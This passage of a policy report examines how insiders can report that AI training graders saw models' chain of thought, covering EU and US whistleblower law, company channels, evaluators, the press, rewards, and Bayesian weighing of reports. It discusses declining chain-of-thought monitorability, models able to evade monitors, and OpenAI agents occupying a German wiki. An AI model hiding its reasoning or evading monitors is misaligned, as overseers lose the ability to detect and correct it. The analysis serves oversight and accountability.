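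Article 53 requires providers to keep up-to-date technical documentation of how they trained and tested a model. Annex XI lists its contents, including training methods, key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". This is directly relevant to the running claim, because a grader that scores only outcomes gives the reward R(x, y), while one that also receives the reasoning gives R(x, c, y). If a developer deliberately used the second but documented the first, the documentation is wrong.

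An accidental exposure is less clear-cut. The developer could argue that the documentation correctly describes the design and that an error isn't a design choice. An investigator could reply that Article 53 requires documentation of the training process, which includes what actually happened during training. This reply is much stronger if the developer discovered the error and left the documentation unchanged.

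According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, developers need to give the AI Office this documentation only on request, and the request must state its legal basis. An inaccurate description of the graders could therefore stay in a company's files for years unless somebody gives the Office a reason to ask.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission counts loss of control as a systemic risk. If a developer relies on chain-of-thought monitoring to prevent loss of control, an engineer who knows that a faulty grader made the monitoring unreliable may have grounds to report a breach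 of Article 55.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary way to comply with these general duties. A company that signs the Code must send the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk by the time it puts the model on the market. The report contains a high-level description of the model's architecture and training method, and a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable. The company can redact the report only where national security laws require it.

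The Model Report must also describe the limitations of safety measures, and the Code gives the example of training on undesirable behaviour that makes future instances harder to identify. A grader that penalises suspicious reasoning could have this effect, so a company that knew about such a grader would have trouble justifying leaving it out. But a high-level description of training needn't list every grader, and a report could comply with the Code without mentioning one that the company had no reason to think harmful.

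If a company learns something after releasing a model that materially undermines its justification for accepting the risks, it must update the Model Report within a reasonable time and give the Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. An engineer's dated message about a faulty grader would help establish when the company learned of the problem.

Insiders can also help establish when a company learned of a serious incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about it weeks earlier. The Code sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, and nobody has said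 publicly which duty OpenAI's report fell under. An insider with the first internal alert could help the Office work out whether OpenAI reported late.

### What should OpenAI have reported about Astra?

*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) connects the dispute over Astra to the Code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and Constantin says the Code turns this request into a filing with the AI Office. The public argument was mostly about whether people can still monitor Astra, not about what OpenAI filed. OpenAI signed the Code in full, but outsiders can't read the Model Report.

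Constantin's reading is broadly right, though the Code is less explicit than that reading suggests. The Code requires information that helps the Office understand material changes in risk. One of its examples is information about whether safety measures still work, such as whether a model's chain of thought is "less legible by humans". OpenAI could argue that this doesn't describe Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. A chain of thought can be easy to read even if it leaves out the incriminating part.

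That argument would be a poor reason to omit the subject. Legibility is only one example of a broader category, and OpenAI reported a substantial fall in monitorability in its system card. It wrote in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade its monitors "under adversarial conditions". A regulator would need both facts to judge whether monitoring still works.

The Code's examples also include a summary of any novel architecture that materially improves efficiency or capabilities. If recurrent depth did this for Astra, the summary belonged in the Model Report. OpenAI may therefore have confidentially given the AI Office the detail that The Information's source leaked. There is no public evidence that OpenAI left the summary out.

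An insider who hasn't read the filing could still help the Office test it. Suppose an engineer reports that OpenAI compared small models with and without looping, and that less of the reasoning was visible in the looped models. The engineer gives the date of the experiment and the name of the internal report. If OpenAI said in the filing that the architecture had no effect on monitorability, the Office can ask it for the experiment and an explanation. If OpenAI already described the result there, the engineer's account supports the filing.

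The engineer might find it harder to show reasonable grounds for suspecting a breach, because the experiment breaks no rule and, unlike the person who drafted the Model Report, they don't know what the company filed. The company's public statements can help. OpenAI said that changes to the architecture had not caused Astra's fall in monitorability, so an engineer with evidence that they had could reasonably suspect that the filing contained the same claim.

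Later, in its November study, OpenAI called monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases" and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. If the justification for releasing Astra relied on chain-of-thought monitoring, the Office would want to know when the researchers reached that conclusion and whether the company then reconsidered the filing.

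Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still partly define the terms of their own compliance and needn't disclose that matters such as when to stop testing were decisions they made. Better filings alone wouldn't solve this problem. One developer might say that it "graded the chain of thought" only if it did so deliberately, while another might count an accidental exposure of 1.5% of attempts. An insider can explain which definition the company used and who chose it. But if no rule required the company to disclose that choice, the Directive may not protect an insider who discloses it.

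### Staff outside the EU

The EU's whistleblower protection doesn't cover many of the people who know most about training, because much of that work takes place in the United States and Britain. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names OpenAI Ireland Ltd, in Dublin, as Astra's provider. The AI Office therefore has a company within the EU to deal with, but an engineer in San Francisco doesn't gain an Irish employment contract as a result.

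AIWI says that a California employee can use the inbox but wouldn't have the Directive's protection against retaliation, because that protection applies to people whose contracts come under EU law. The employee might be protected through the Securities and Exchange Commission if the company materially misled its shareholders, but that requires a separate procedure.

American staff also need to be careful with documents, because the federal trade-secret immunity described earlier covers confidential reports to lawyers and to federal, state and local officials, but not to foreign regulators. An engineer in San Francisco who uploads reward code to the AI Office could therefore face a trade-secret claim, even if sending the same code to California's Attorney General would have been immune. Describing the fault and identifying the training run, without sending the code, is safer, and a lawyer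 can advise on anything further.

The Directive doesn't bind Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. British law protects reports that someone has broken a legal obligation, even one under foreign law. But its simplest route for reporting outside the company is through regulators on an official list, which doesn't include the AI Office. Someone who reports to the Office has to meet a stricter test. Among other things, they must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and must usually have told their employer first unless they have reason to fear retaliation or concealment of the evidence.

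Protection also varies within the EU, because governments may go beyond the Directive's minimum. Ireland also protects reports of danger to any individual's health or safety, and allows compensation of up to five years' pay for unfair dismissal. Germany doesn't require companies or authorities to offer anonymous channels, though this doesn't affect the AI Office's own inbox. Where a national law relies on a fixed list of EU acts, a court may have to decide whether that law covers the AI Act.

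### Companies and models with fewer duties

When the Code came out in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, and Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they have to meet the requirements another way. An insider at such a company couldn't report a missing Model Report as a breach in itself. They would have to show that the technical documentation was wrong or that the company's risk management fell short of Article 55, which leaves more room for argument.

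Signatories also make a weaker promise about retaliation. The Code's examples of a "healthy risk culture" include not retaliating against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. The wording has no geographical limit, so the Office could count it against a signatory if it fired an employee in California for such a disclosure, but the employee couldn't sue under the Code.

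What the Office can do with a report also depends on when the model was released. Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Claude Opus 4, whose chains of thought Anthropic exposed to oversight during training, is one of these models. A report about its training might help the Office understand later models, but might not yet describe a breach it can act on.

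### What the AI Office can do with an anonymous tip

An anonymous tip rarely proves a breach by itself, but the Office can use it to decide what to request. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a formal request to a provider must identify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Asking for the grader inputs from a specific training run is much better than asking the provider to describe its training, but only an insider is likely to know which run matters.

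A developer can be fined for falsely telling the Office, in reply to a formal request, that graders don't see the reasoning, whereas saying the same thing in a blog post may create no specific duty under the AI Act. A precise question could reveal who sent the tip, though. The Office could reduce that risk by asking for the inputs from many runs, or by sending the same question to several developers.

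If the documents aren't enough, the Office can evaluate the model, and Article 92 lets it request access to source code. Testing the finished model would reveal little about the graders, so the Office would need the reward code or the logs. The Act's powers over general-purpose models don't expressly include searching a developer's offices or compelling individual engineers to give evidence. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which would make it easier to follow up a tip.

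Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. That may work well for an honest mistake, but if a tip alleges concealment, an informal conversation could give the company time to prepare its explanation. The Office would then have good reason to secure the records first.

The AI Office has a small staff for its job. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Safety unit to 100 people. Their statement is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also called for a whistleblower channel. A panel of 60 independent experts now supports the Office, but it also supports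 the national authorities.

The Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026 (Mätzler dates them to the 24th, Mondaq to the 29th). Some concerned the safety, security and outside evaluation of advanced models, while others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Neither Mätzler nor Mondaq mentions an insider's report as the trigger. As of early December 2026, the Commission didn't appear to have published figures on reports received through the tool or publicly linked any enforcement action to such a report.

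### The EU and California compared

The table compares the legal position in the two places. The California column combines SB 53 with the state's general whistleblower law.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection, if EU countries' law applies to them | Employees reporting violations; only covered employees reporting dangers |
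| What they can report | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of law, and catastrophic dangers that break no law |
| Regulator's response | Feedback promised within three months, or six in exceptional cases | No deadline in SB 53 |
| Proof of retaliation | Court presumes it after a report and a detriment | Employee must first show that the report contributed |
| Trade secrets | Allowed if reasonably thought necessary to reveal the breach | Exception in the general law, but not in SB 53's protection for covered employees |
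| Going to the press | Protected under certain conditions | Not protected by these laws |
| Public figures | None found by early December 2026 | Annual report on covered employees from 2027 |

An engineer in Paris who finds a false statement about graders is better off under EU law, especially if the evidence is confidential. A covered employee in San Francisco who fears a catastrophe but can't point to a broken rule is better off reporting to the Attorney General. That employee could also send the AI Office an anonymous description of the problem, and the two regulators could compare the answers the developer gives them. But both reports may come from the same person, in which case the second doesn't corroborate the first.

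## Other routes for a report: federal law, other states, company channels, evaluators and the press

An engineer in Seattle who learns that a grader received the chain of thought probably can't use California's whistleblower law, and the EU AI Office can't stop an American employer from firing them. Their remaining options are federal laws written for other industries, the company's own hotline, outside evaluators and the press. The table compares these routes, along with New York's, as they stood in late 2026.

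| Recipient | Who has legal protection | Can the recipient demand records? | When the public might learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | People reporting possible securities violations | Yes | Often years later, if the agency brings a case |
| US Justice Department, through a fraud lawsuit | Employees, contractors and agents | Yes | When the court unseals the lawsuit |
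| Congress | Staff of listed companies who report fraud; few others | Committees with subpoena power can | Whenever a member decides to publish |
| New York State agencies | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Depends on the agency | Usually after enforcement |
| The company | Depends on state law and company policy | It already has them | When the company chooses |
| An outside evaluator | Almost nobody | Only what its contract allows | When it publishes a report |
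| A journalist | Almost nobody in the US | No | Within days or weeks |

### Federal law today

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that protections for private-sector staff mostly apply only to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud.

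For AI staff, a federal whistleblower report usually means a report of securities fraud. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they can seek protection under the Dodd-Frank Act when a listed or SEC-registered company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or soliciting investors. The SEC has settled charges that two investment advisers overstated their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". But those cases concerned whether the firms were using AI as they claimed. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had misdescribed its graders and that investors cared.

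If the government is a customer, the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on its behalf over money obtained by fraud and keep a share of what the government recovers. Suppose a developer won a federal contract partly by assuring the agency that no grader had seen the model's chain of thought. An engineer with the grader's logs could sue if the developer knew the assurance was false and it mattered to the agency's decision to pay. The suit begins under seal while the Justice Department investigates, so the public may hear nothing for years.

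### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would extend protection to dangers that break no law. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report either of two things:

- An "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. Saunders's account of engineers being able to take GPT-4 from OpenAI would fit this definition.
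- An "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. The threshold for danger is much lower than SB 53's, which requires a threat to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property.

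The words "failure to appropriately respond" could still make protection harder to get. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), argues that a whistleblower would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately. Suppose an engineer reports a faulty grader, and the company opens an inquiry but releases the model anyway. The company could say that it responded appropriately. The objection is a good one, but the bill reduces the problem by protecting anyone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is a violation. The engineer would not need proof that the response was inadequate, only a reasonable belief that it was.

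A dismissed worker would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. They would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. A worker who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

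"Twice their lost pay" may be much less than it sounds if unvested shares don't count as pay. An engineer who earns $400,000 a year in salary and $1 million a year in vesting shares, and who spends two years out of work, would get $1.6 million if only salary counts and $5.6 million if the shares count too. Gitau and colleagues say that case law on unvested equity is unsettled, and they want the bill to cover it explicitly. They also want protection for workers' immigration status, and a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a report.

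The bill has gaps that matter for claims about training. It wouldn't protect evaluators' staff from retaliation by the developer, because they have no employment relationship with it. It doesn't protect disclosure to the press. It also excludes breaches of state law, so someone reporting that a developer broke its SB 53 framework would still depend on California law unless the same facts revealed a federal violation or a serious danger.

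The bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information but has no section on trade secrets, and the existing federal immunity for trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law. An engineer who sent reward code to a regulator to show a danger that broke no law might therefore have a good claim for wrongful dismissal and still face a trade-secret suit. The bill also gives regulators no new power to demand a developer's logs.

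### The bill's prospects

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. His office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

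In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, quote Senator John Kennedy as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably also in the old Congress's final weeks after them.

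Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so supporters of Grassley's bill would have to reintroduce it. Three of its original co-sponsors are Democrats, whose party will control both chambers, but President Trump could still veto it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has just won a seat in the House, also wants federal protection for AI whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

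A member of Congress can already receive a report, and can make it public in a speech without being sued. But individual members have little power to verify it. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI refused to tell members about other incidents. A committee with subpoena power could demand the relevant logs, and an insider could tell it which ones to ask for.

### Would federal law displace the states' protections?

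Unlike its main rivals, Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released one of these rivals, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Sayidali and colleagues say the draft also includes whistleblower protections.

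The draft would override state laws on how developers build models. The override would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. The drafters later split the draft into separate bills and put the rules for the most powerful models into the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the legislation would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

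Anthropic privately circulated its own draft federal bill in autumn 2026, and the text leaked. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who is strongly critical of the proposal, says it would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Those requirements don't include a ban on retaliation, so if his description is accurate, SB 53's protection for employees who report catastrophic dangers could survive, though a court might have to decide.

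The indirect loss could still be serious. California protects an employee who reports that a large developer broke its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. If federal law cancelled that duty, breaking the framework might no longer be a violation, and the anti-retaliation rule, though still in force, would protect fewer reports. Legislators could avoid this by expressly preserving both the state whistleblower laws and the duties they depend on.

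Under the Anthropic draft, the federal government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a court in Washington that the risk was imminent. The Secretary would have to explain specifically how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and insiders would often be the best source for that explanation. But any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the language on state laws. According to Wiblin, the changes Anthropic had described would let states set standards for evaluators and require kill switches, but not halt training themselves.

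### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower section like SB 53's. An insider there would rely on the state's general law, Labor Law section 740, which covers reports of substantial and specific dangers as well as violations. It also protects former employees and many independent contractors, though people usually have to try to tell the employer before going to a public body. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, and insiders there can report breaches of the duties it imposes. The state's general Whistleblower Act, as amended from 2025, protects good-faith reports of violations and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. So in both states, an engineer who wants to report a serious but lawful danger may get more help from the general whistleblower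 law than from the AI law. Neither general law guarantees that the agency receiving the report can demand the reward code.

### Company channels

Reporting a faulty grader internally is the quickest way to get it fixed, because the recipient already has the code and logs. But outsiders learn the least from this route, because the company decides whether to publish what it finds.

The three leading US developers have published different kinds of commitment:

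| Company | Published commitment | Main limitation for a report about graders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, and an anonymous hotline | The company investigates itself |
| Anthropic | In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, an anonymous way to tell a designated officer that the company has broken that policy, with protection from retaliation | Covers breaches of one policy, which may say nothing about graders |
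| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct, which bans retaliation and offers a helpline | Written for ordinary misconduct such as bribery, not AI training |

Anthropic also promised in its policy that nondisparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that such a clause existed. The second promise addresses the secrecy that made OpenAI's exit agreements hard to detect. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so an auditor should check which of these promises the current version keeps.

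The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that the company had done so after press reports about its restrictive agreements. In its Publish Your Policies campaign, AIWI asked the other developers to publish theirs and to provide evidence that their whistleblowing systems work.

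The second request is harder to meet. A scorecard can show whether a policy protects contractors or names someone outside the chain of command, but not whether a manager would obey it. OpenAI did best on publication, but its dismissals of safety staff have caused more public dispute than any other company's. A board member should ask how many safety reports came in last year, how long the company took to close them, and how many of the people who made them still work there. If a company with thousands of staff has received no reports, the board should find out whether staff know the channel exists.

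### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator may understand a report about graders better than any government office would. For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI let METR's team spend six days in its offices. The Free Press Journal reports that the team was there to study how the models had behaved, and KJZZ reports that it examined internal records related to the attack. METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, much faster than most regulators work.

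OpenAI set the terms of METR's access, which covered one incident. METR had six days with records of what agents did during an attack, which wouldn't normally be enough to establish what graders received when OpenAI trained the model. METR would need the reward code or the grader logs to establish that, and it has no legal power to demand either. An insider could tell METR what to ask for, but OpenAI could refuse to provide it.

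The pledges of September 2026 go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would let evaluators such as METR verify that it follows its safety commitments and assess its models' alignment. Sam Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a "great idea" and said OpenAI would expand access too. The White House accord that followed is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator would face criticism but no legal penalty.

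If "employee-like access" includes searching the code and talking to engineers, an evaluator could check the report's example claim about graders much as an internal auditor would. But the contracts matter more than the pledge, so a regulator should ask whether they let the evaluator choose which training runs to examine, speak to staff without a manager present, and publish findings the company dislikes.

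Staff can't yet assume they may speak freely. Anthropic has at least told its employees what they may share with METR. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI wrote that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. But OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which of the dismissed researchers' conversations it considered unacceptable. Until a company puts its rules in writing, a cautious engineer would ask for permission before each conversation, and asking reveals to the company who is talking.

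Gitau and colleagues point out that an evaluator's own staff may also see a developer report test results selectively, or set up a test in a way that predictably understates what a model can do. But the developer could cut off their access, and US whistleblower law offers them little help. An engineer who tells METR about a grader lacks protection, and the METR researcher who passes the information to a regulator may lack it too. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. As precedent, they cite the Supreme Court's ruling that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for people who report fraud extend to employees of a listed company's contractors.

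### The press and support groups

In the United States, people who go to a newspaper usually give up legal protection. Private employers can dismiss them for leaking confidential information, and neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill changes that. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent, much as EU law already does.

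People still go to the press because it can work quickly. In 2024, press coverage made OpenAI abandon its threat to former staff's vested equity within days, when the law offered them little help. The leak of Anthropic's draft bill led to a promise to rewrite part of it. Koch and his co-authors say that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing such incidents.

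A journalist can't compel OpenAI to hand over a log, but can look for a second source and ask the company a precise question. The result depends on what the source can provide. A reporter can try to confirm a specific claim, such as "A grader saw the reasoning in this run, and the company knew by July," and drop it if that fails. A reporter may refuse to name a source in court, but the company can still identify the source from its own access records.

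Support groups are useful before someone chooses a route. AIWI advises AI insiders and has set up Third Opinion, a service that lets them ask outside experts questions anonymously. An engineer could ask, without naming the company, whether it is dangerous to pass a model's reasoning to a grader. Anything more specific should go to a lawyer first, because the federal trade-secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to support groups. Legal privilege may also protect the conversation with the lawyer if the company later demands the group's records.

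### Paying for tips

Grassley's bill offers no rewards. The obvious model for adding them is the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what the government collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In its annual report for the year to September 2024, the SEC said it had awarded more than $255 million to 47 people. It received about 25,000 tips that year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them, so a reward programme needs staff who can pick out the useful tips.

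Research on fraud suggests that financial rewards bring in more reports without lowering their quality. Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared health care with other industries. Health care companies bill the government for much of their work, so their employees can often collect rewards under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the detected frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries, and the researchers found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous suits. The comparison is imperfect because health care differs from other industries in many ways besides rewards.

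*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) dealt with much of that problem by using appeals court decisions that made False Claims Act rewards easier or harder to win in different parts of the country. Where the incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more suits. The Justice Department also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share settled. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares would probably have fallen.

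These studies are about fraud, where there is usually money to recover. An important grader error may not lead to a fine, and then a percentage reward would be worth nothing. Even if there is a fine, a share of it could be too small to make up for what the whistleblower loses. If California paid 10% to 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, the whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000, while the engineer in the earlier example, dismissed after 18 months, would lose $2.5 million in unvested shares. The same percentages of the EU's €15 million fine would be €1.5 million to €4.5 million, which might be enough to change that engineer's mind, but the AI Office's tool doesn't pay for tips.

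## How to weigh a report, and what silence shows

Suppose an anonymous account posts this about a newly released model: "Their graders were reading the reasoning all along, and management buried it." According to the developer's system card, no automated grader saw the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Regulators and journalists should both start by working out what the post claims, even though only regulators can demand records.

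### From a post to a question

The post's two claims are more useful when restated so that someone could check them. The first is that, in at least one reinforcement-learning run for this model, the training software passed the chain of thought to an automated grader. The second is that a manager knew this before the company published the system card. The first could be true and the second false, as when Anthropic's graders received the reasoning and nobody noticed. The restated claims should also be compared with the developer's exact words, because one faulty run would contradict a statement that the developer "never" does this, but not a statement that it "aims to avoid" doing it.

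The next step is to work out whether the source's role would have let them read the grader's input themselves. If the source won't give a job title, the account may still contain a detail that only people in some jobs would know, such as the internal name of a training environment. A correct detail that was never public is good evidence that the source had access, but weaker evidence that the rest of the account is right.

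The next step is to separate what the source saw from what they inferred, which is easiest to do one sentence at a time. The person who wrote the post may have seen a log in which a grader's input included the reasoning, and inferred that the log came from the released model and not from an abandoned experiment. Or they may have noticed that the model's reasoning had become blander and guessed that a grader was responsible, in which case they have no direct evidence about graders. Asking the source "What was on your screen, and which run was it?" usually reveals the difference.

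Both sides have motives. The source may resent a manager, own shares in a competitor or want the whole industry to slow down. The developer may be about to go public or may fear a fine. These motives are reasons to look harder, but they can't settle much by themselves, because almost everyone with inside knowledge has some stake in the company or quarrel with it. A more useful test is whether a statement went against the speaker's interests. An engineer with unvested shares has something to lose by reporting a fault, and so does a company that publishes its own mistake. Motives matter least when the source supplies a record, because it can be checked against the company's own copy, which the source can't alter.

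The next step is to look for corroboration. A second engineer who had independently read the reward code would count, but ten articles about the post would not.

The final step is to ask the developer a question it can answer only by checking its records. A company may sincerely but wrongly answer no to "Do you train on the chain of thought?", so a regulator could instead ask for the grader's input in 300 randomly chosen episodes from each environment in each run. If an error affected 1.5% of the episodes in one environment, that sample would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A journalist can at least ask who has searched the logs and what the search covered.

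### Putting numbers on a report

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Let H be the claim that the developer did not follow its stated method, so that some grader did see the reasoning. Then

odds of H after the evidence = odds of H before it × likelihood ratio.

In this illustration, the regulator gave H a 10% chance of being true before the post appeared, which is odds of 1 to 9. The regulator judges that a post like this would appear in 8% of cases where H is true and 2% of cases where it is false, perhaps as a rumour or a hoax. The likelihood ratio is 8/2 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 9 and the probability rises to 4/13, or about 31%.

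The regulator then receives an authenticated run configuration that lists the chain of thought among the grader's inputs. The regulator thinks such a document is 20 times as probable if H is true as if H is false. The configuration could belong to a run that the company never used for the released model, so it isn't conclusive. The odds become 80 to 9, and the probability rises from 31% to about 90%.

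| Evidence so far | Odds of H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Anonymous post (ratio 4) | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Post and authenticated document (ratio 20) | 80 to 9 | 90% |

Nobody can measure these ratios precisely, so it helps to try others. If the post's ratio is only 2, the probability rises from 10% to 18%, and if the ratio is 10, it rises to 53%. The regulator shouldn't open a formal case on a result that depends on such a guess, but any of these figures would justify asking for the logs.

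The starting figure matters as much. Ten per cent may be too low when a developer claims that no grader ever saw the reasoning, because both Anthropic and OpenAI have found that this happened by mistake in their own training. Someone who starts at 30% would be at 63% after the anonymous post alone. On the other hand, the starting figure should be lower for a developer that has published a thorough search of its grader logs than for one that has only announced a policy.

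The developer's answer is evidence too. Suppose it refuses to release any logs. A company with something to hide might refuse 90% of the time, but one with nothing to hide might still refuse 60% of the time to protect its trade secrets. The ratio is only 1.5, which would raise the regulator's estimate from 31% to 40%. A refusal to say whether anybody had looked would be harder to explain by trade secrets, so its ratio should be higher.

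### Two reports from one origin

Multiplying the ratios works only if each one takes into account the evidence already counted. Suppose two newspapers repeat the anonymous post and add nothing. They would have repeated an interesting post whether or not it was true, so their articles have a ratio of about 1 and the probability stays at 31%. Counting the same ratio of 4 three times would wrongly give odds of 64 to 9, or about 88%.

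If the same person wrote the post and leaked the configuration document, the post adds very little once the regulator has authenticated the document, because someone holding such a document would probably post about it anyway. The regulator should then count only the ratio of 20, which raises the original 10% to 69%, well below 90%.

Two reports can be partly independent. Two engineers who separately read the same log corroborate each other about its contents, but if the log was mislabelled, both are wrong about what it records. An investigator can ask each of them how and when they found out, and whether they would have known without talking to the other. If both give the same wrong date for a run, they probably got it from the same source.

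### When nobody speaks

People often defend a company by saying that somebody would have talked. Whether that is a good defence depends on how many people knew and how likely each was to speak. Suppose that if H were true, N people would know about it, and each would independently speak out within a year with probability q. The chance that all of them stay silent is

s = (1 − q)ᴺ.

If nobody makes a false report, everyone is also silent when H is false. A starting probability h then falls to

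h × s / (h × s + 1 − h).

If H is true and 20 people each have a 2% chance of speaking within a year, they all stay silent 67% of the time. A year of silence therefore lowers the probability of H only from 10% to about 7%. If each person has a 10% chance of speaking, they all stay silent only 12% of the time, and a year of silence lowers the probability of H from 10% to about 1.3%.

The second result is much more reassuring, but it holds only if the 20 people decide independently. They work for the same employer and may all have watched it dismiss a colleague. Suppose there is an even chance that a shared deterrent silences all of them, and that otherwise each has the same 10% chance of speaking. The chance of complete silence is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56, and the original 10% probability falls only to about 5.9%.

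| If a grader did see the reasoning | Chance that nobody speaks in a year | 10% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people know, 2% each | 90% | 9.1% |
| 20 people know, 2% each | 67% | 6.9% |
| 20 people know, 10% each | 12% | 1.3% |
| The same, with an even chance of a shared deterrent | 56% | 5.9% |
| Nobody has noticed | 100% | 10% |

When the same deterrent affects everyone who knows, removing it does far more to make silence reassuring than adding witnesses. Even if a thousand people knew, the figure could not fall below about 5.3%, because half the time the deterrent would silence all of them, just as it would silence the 20. A regulator who wants to rely on silence should therefore look first at contracts, past dismissals and whether staff trust the reporting channel.

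The last row of the table describes Anthropic and OpenAI before they found their grader errors, when their silence was no evidence that the graders worked correctly. Silence is stronger evidence when the team has searched the logs.

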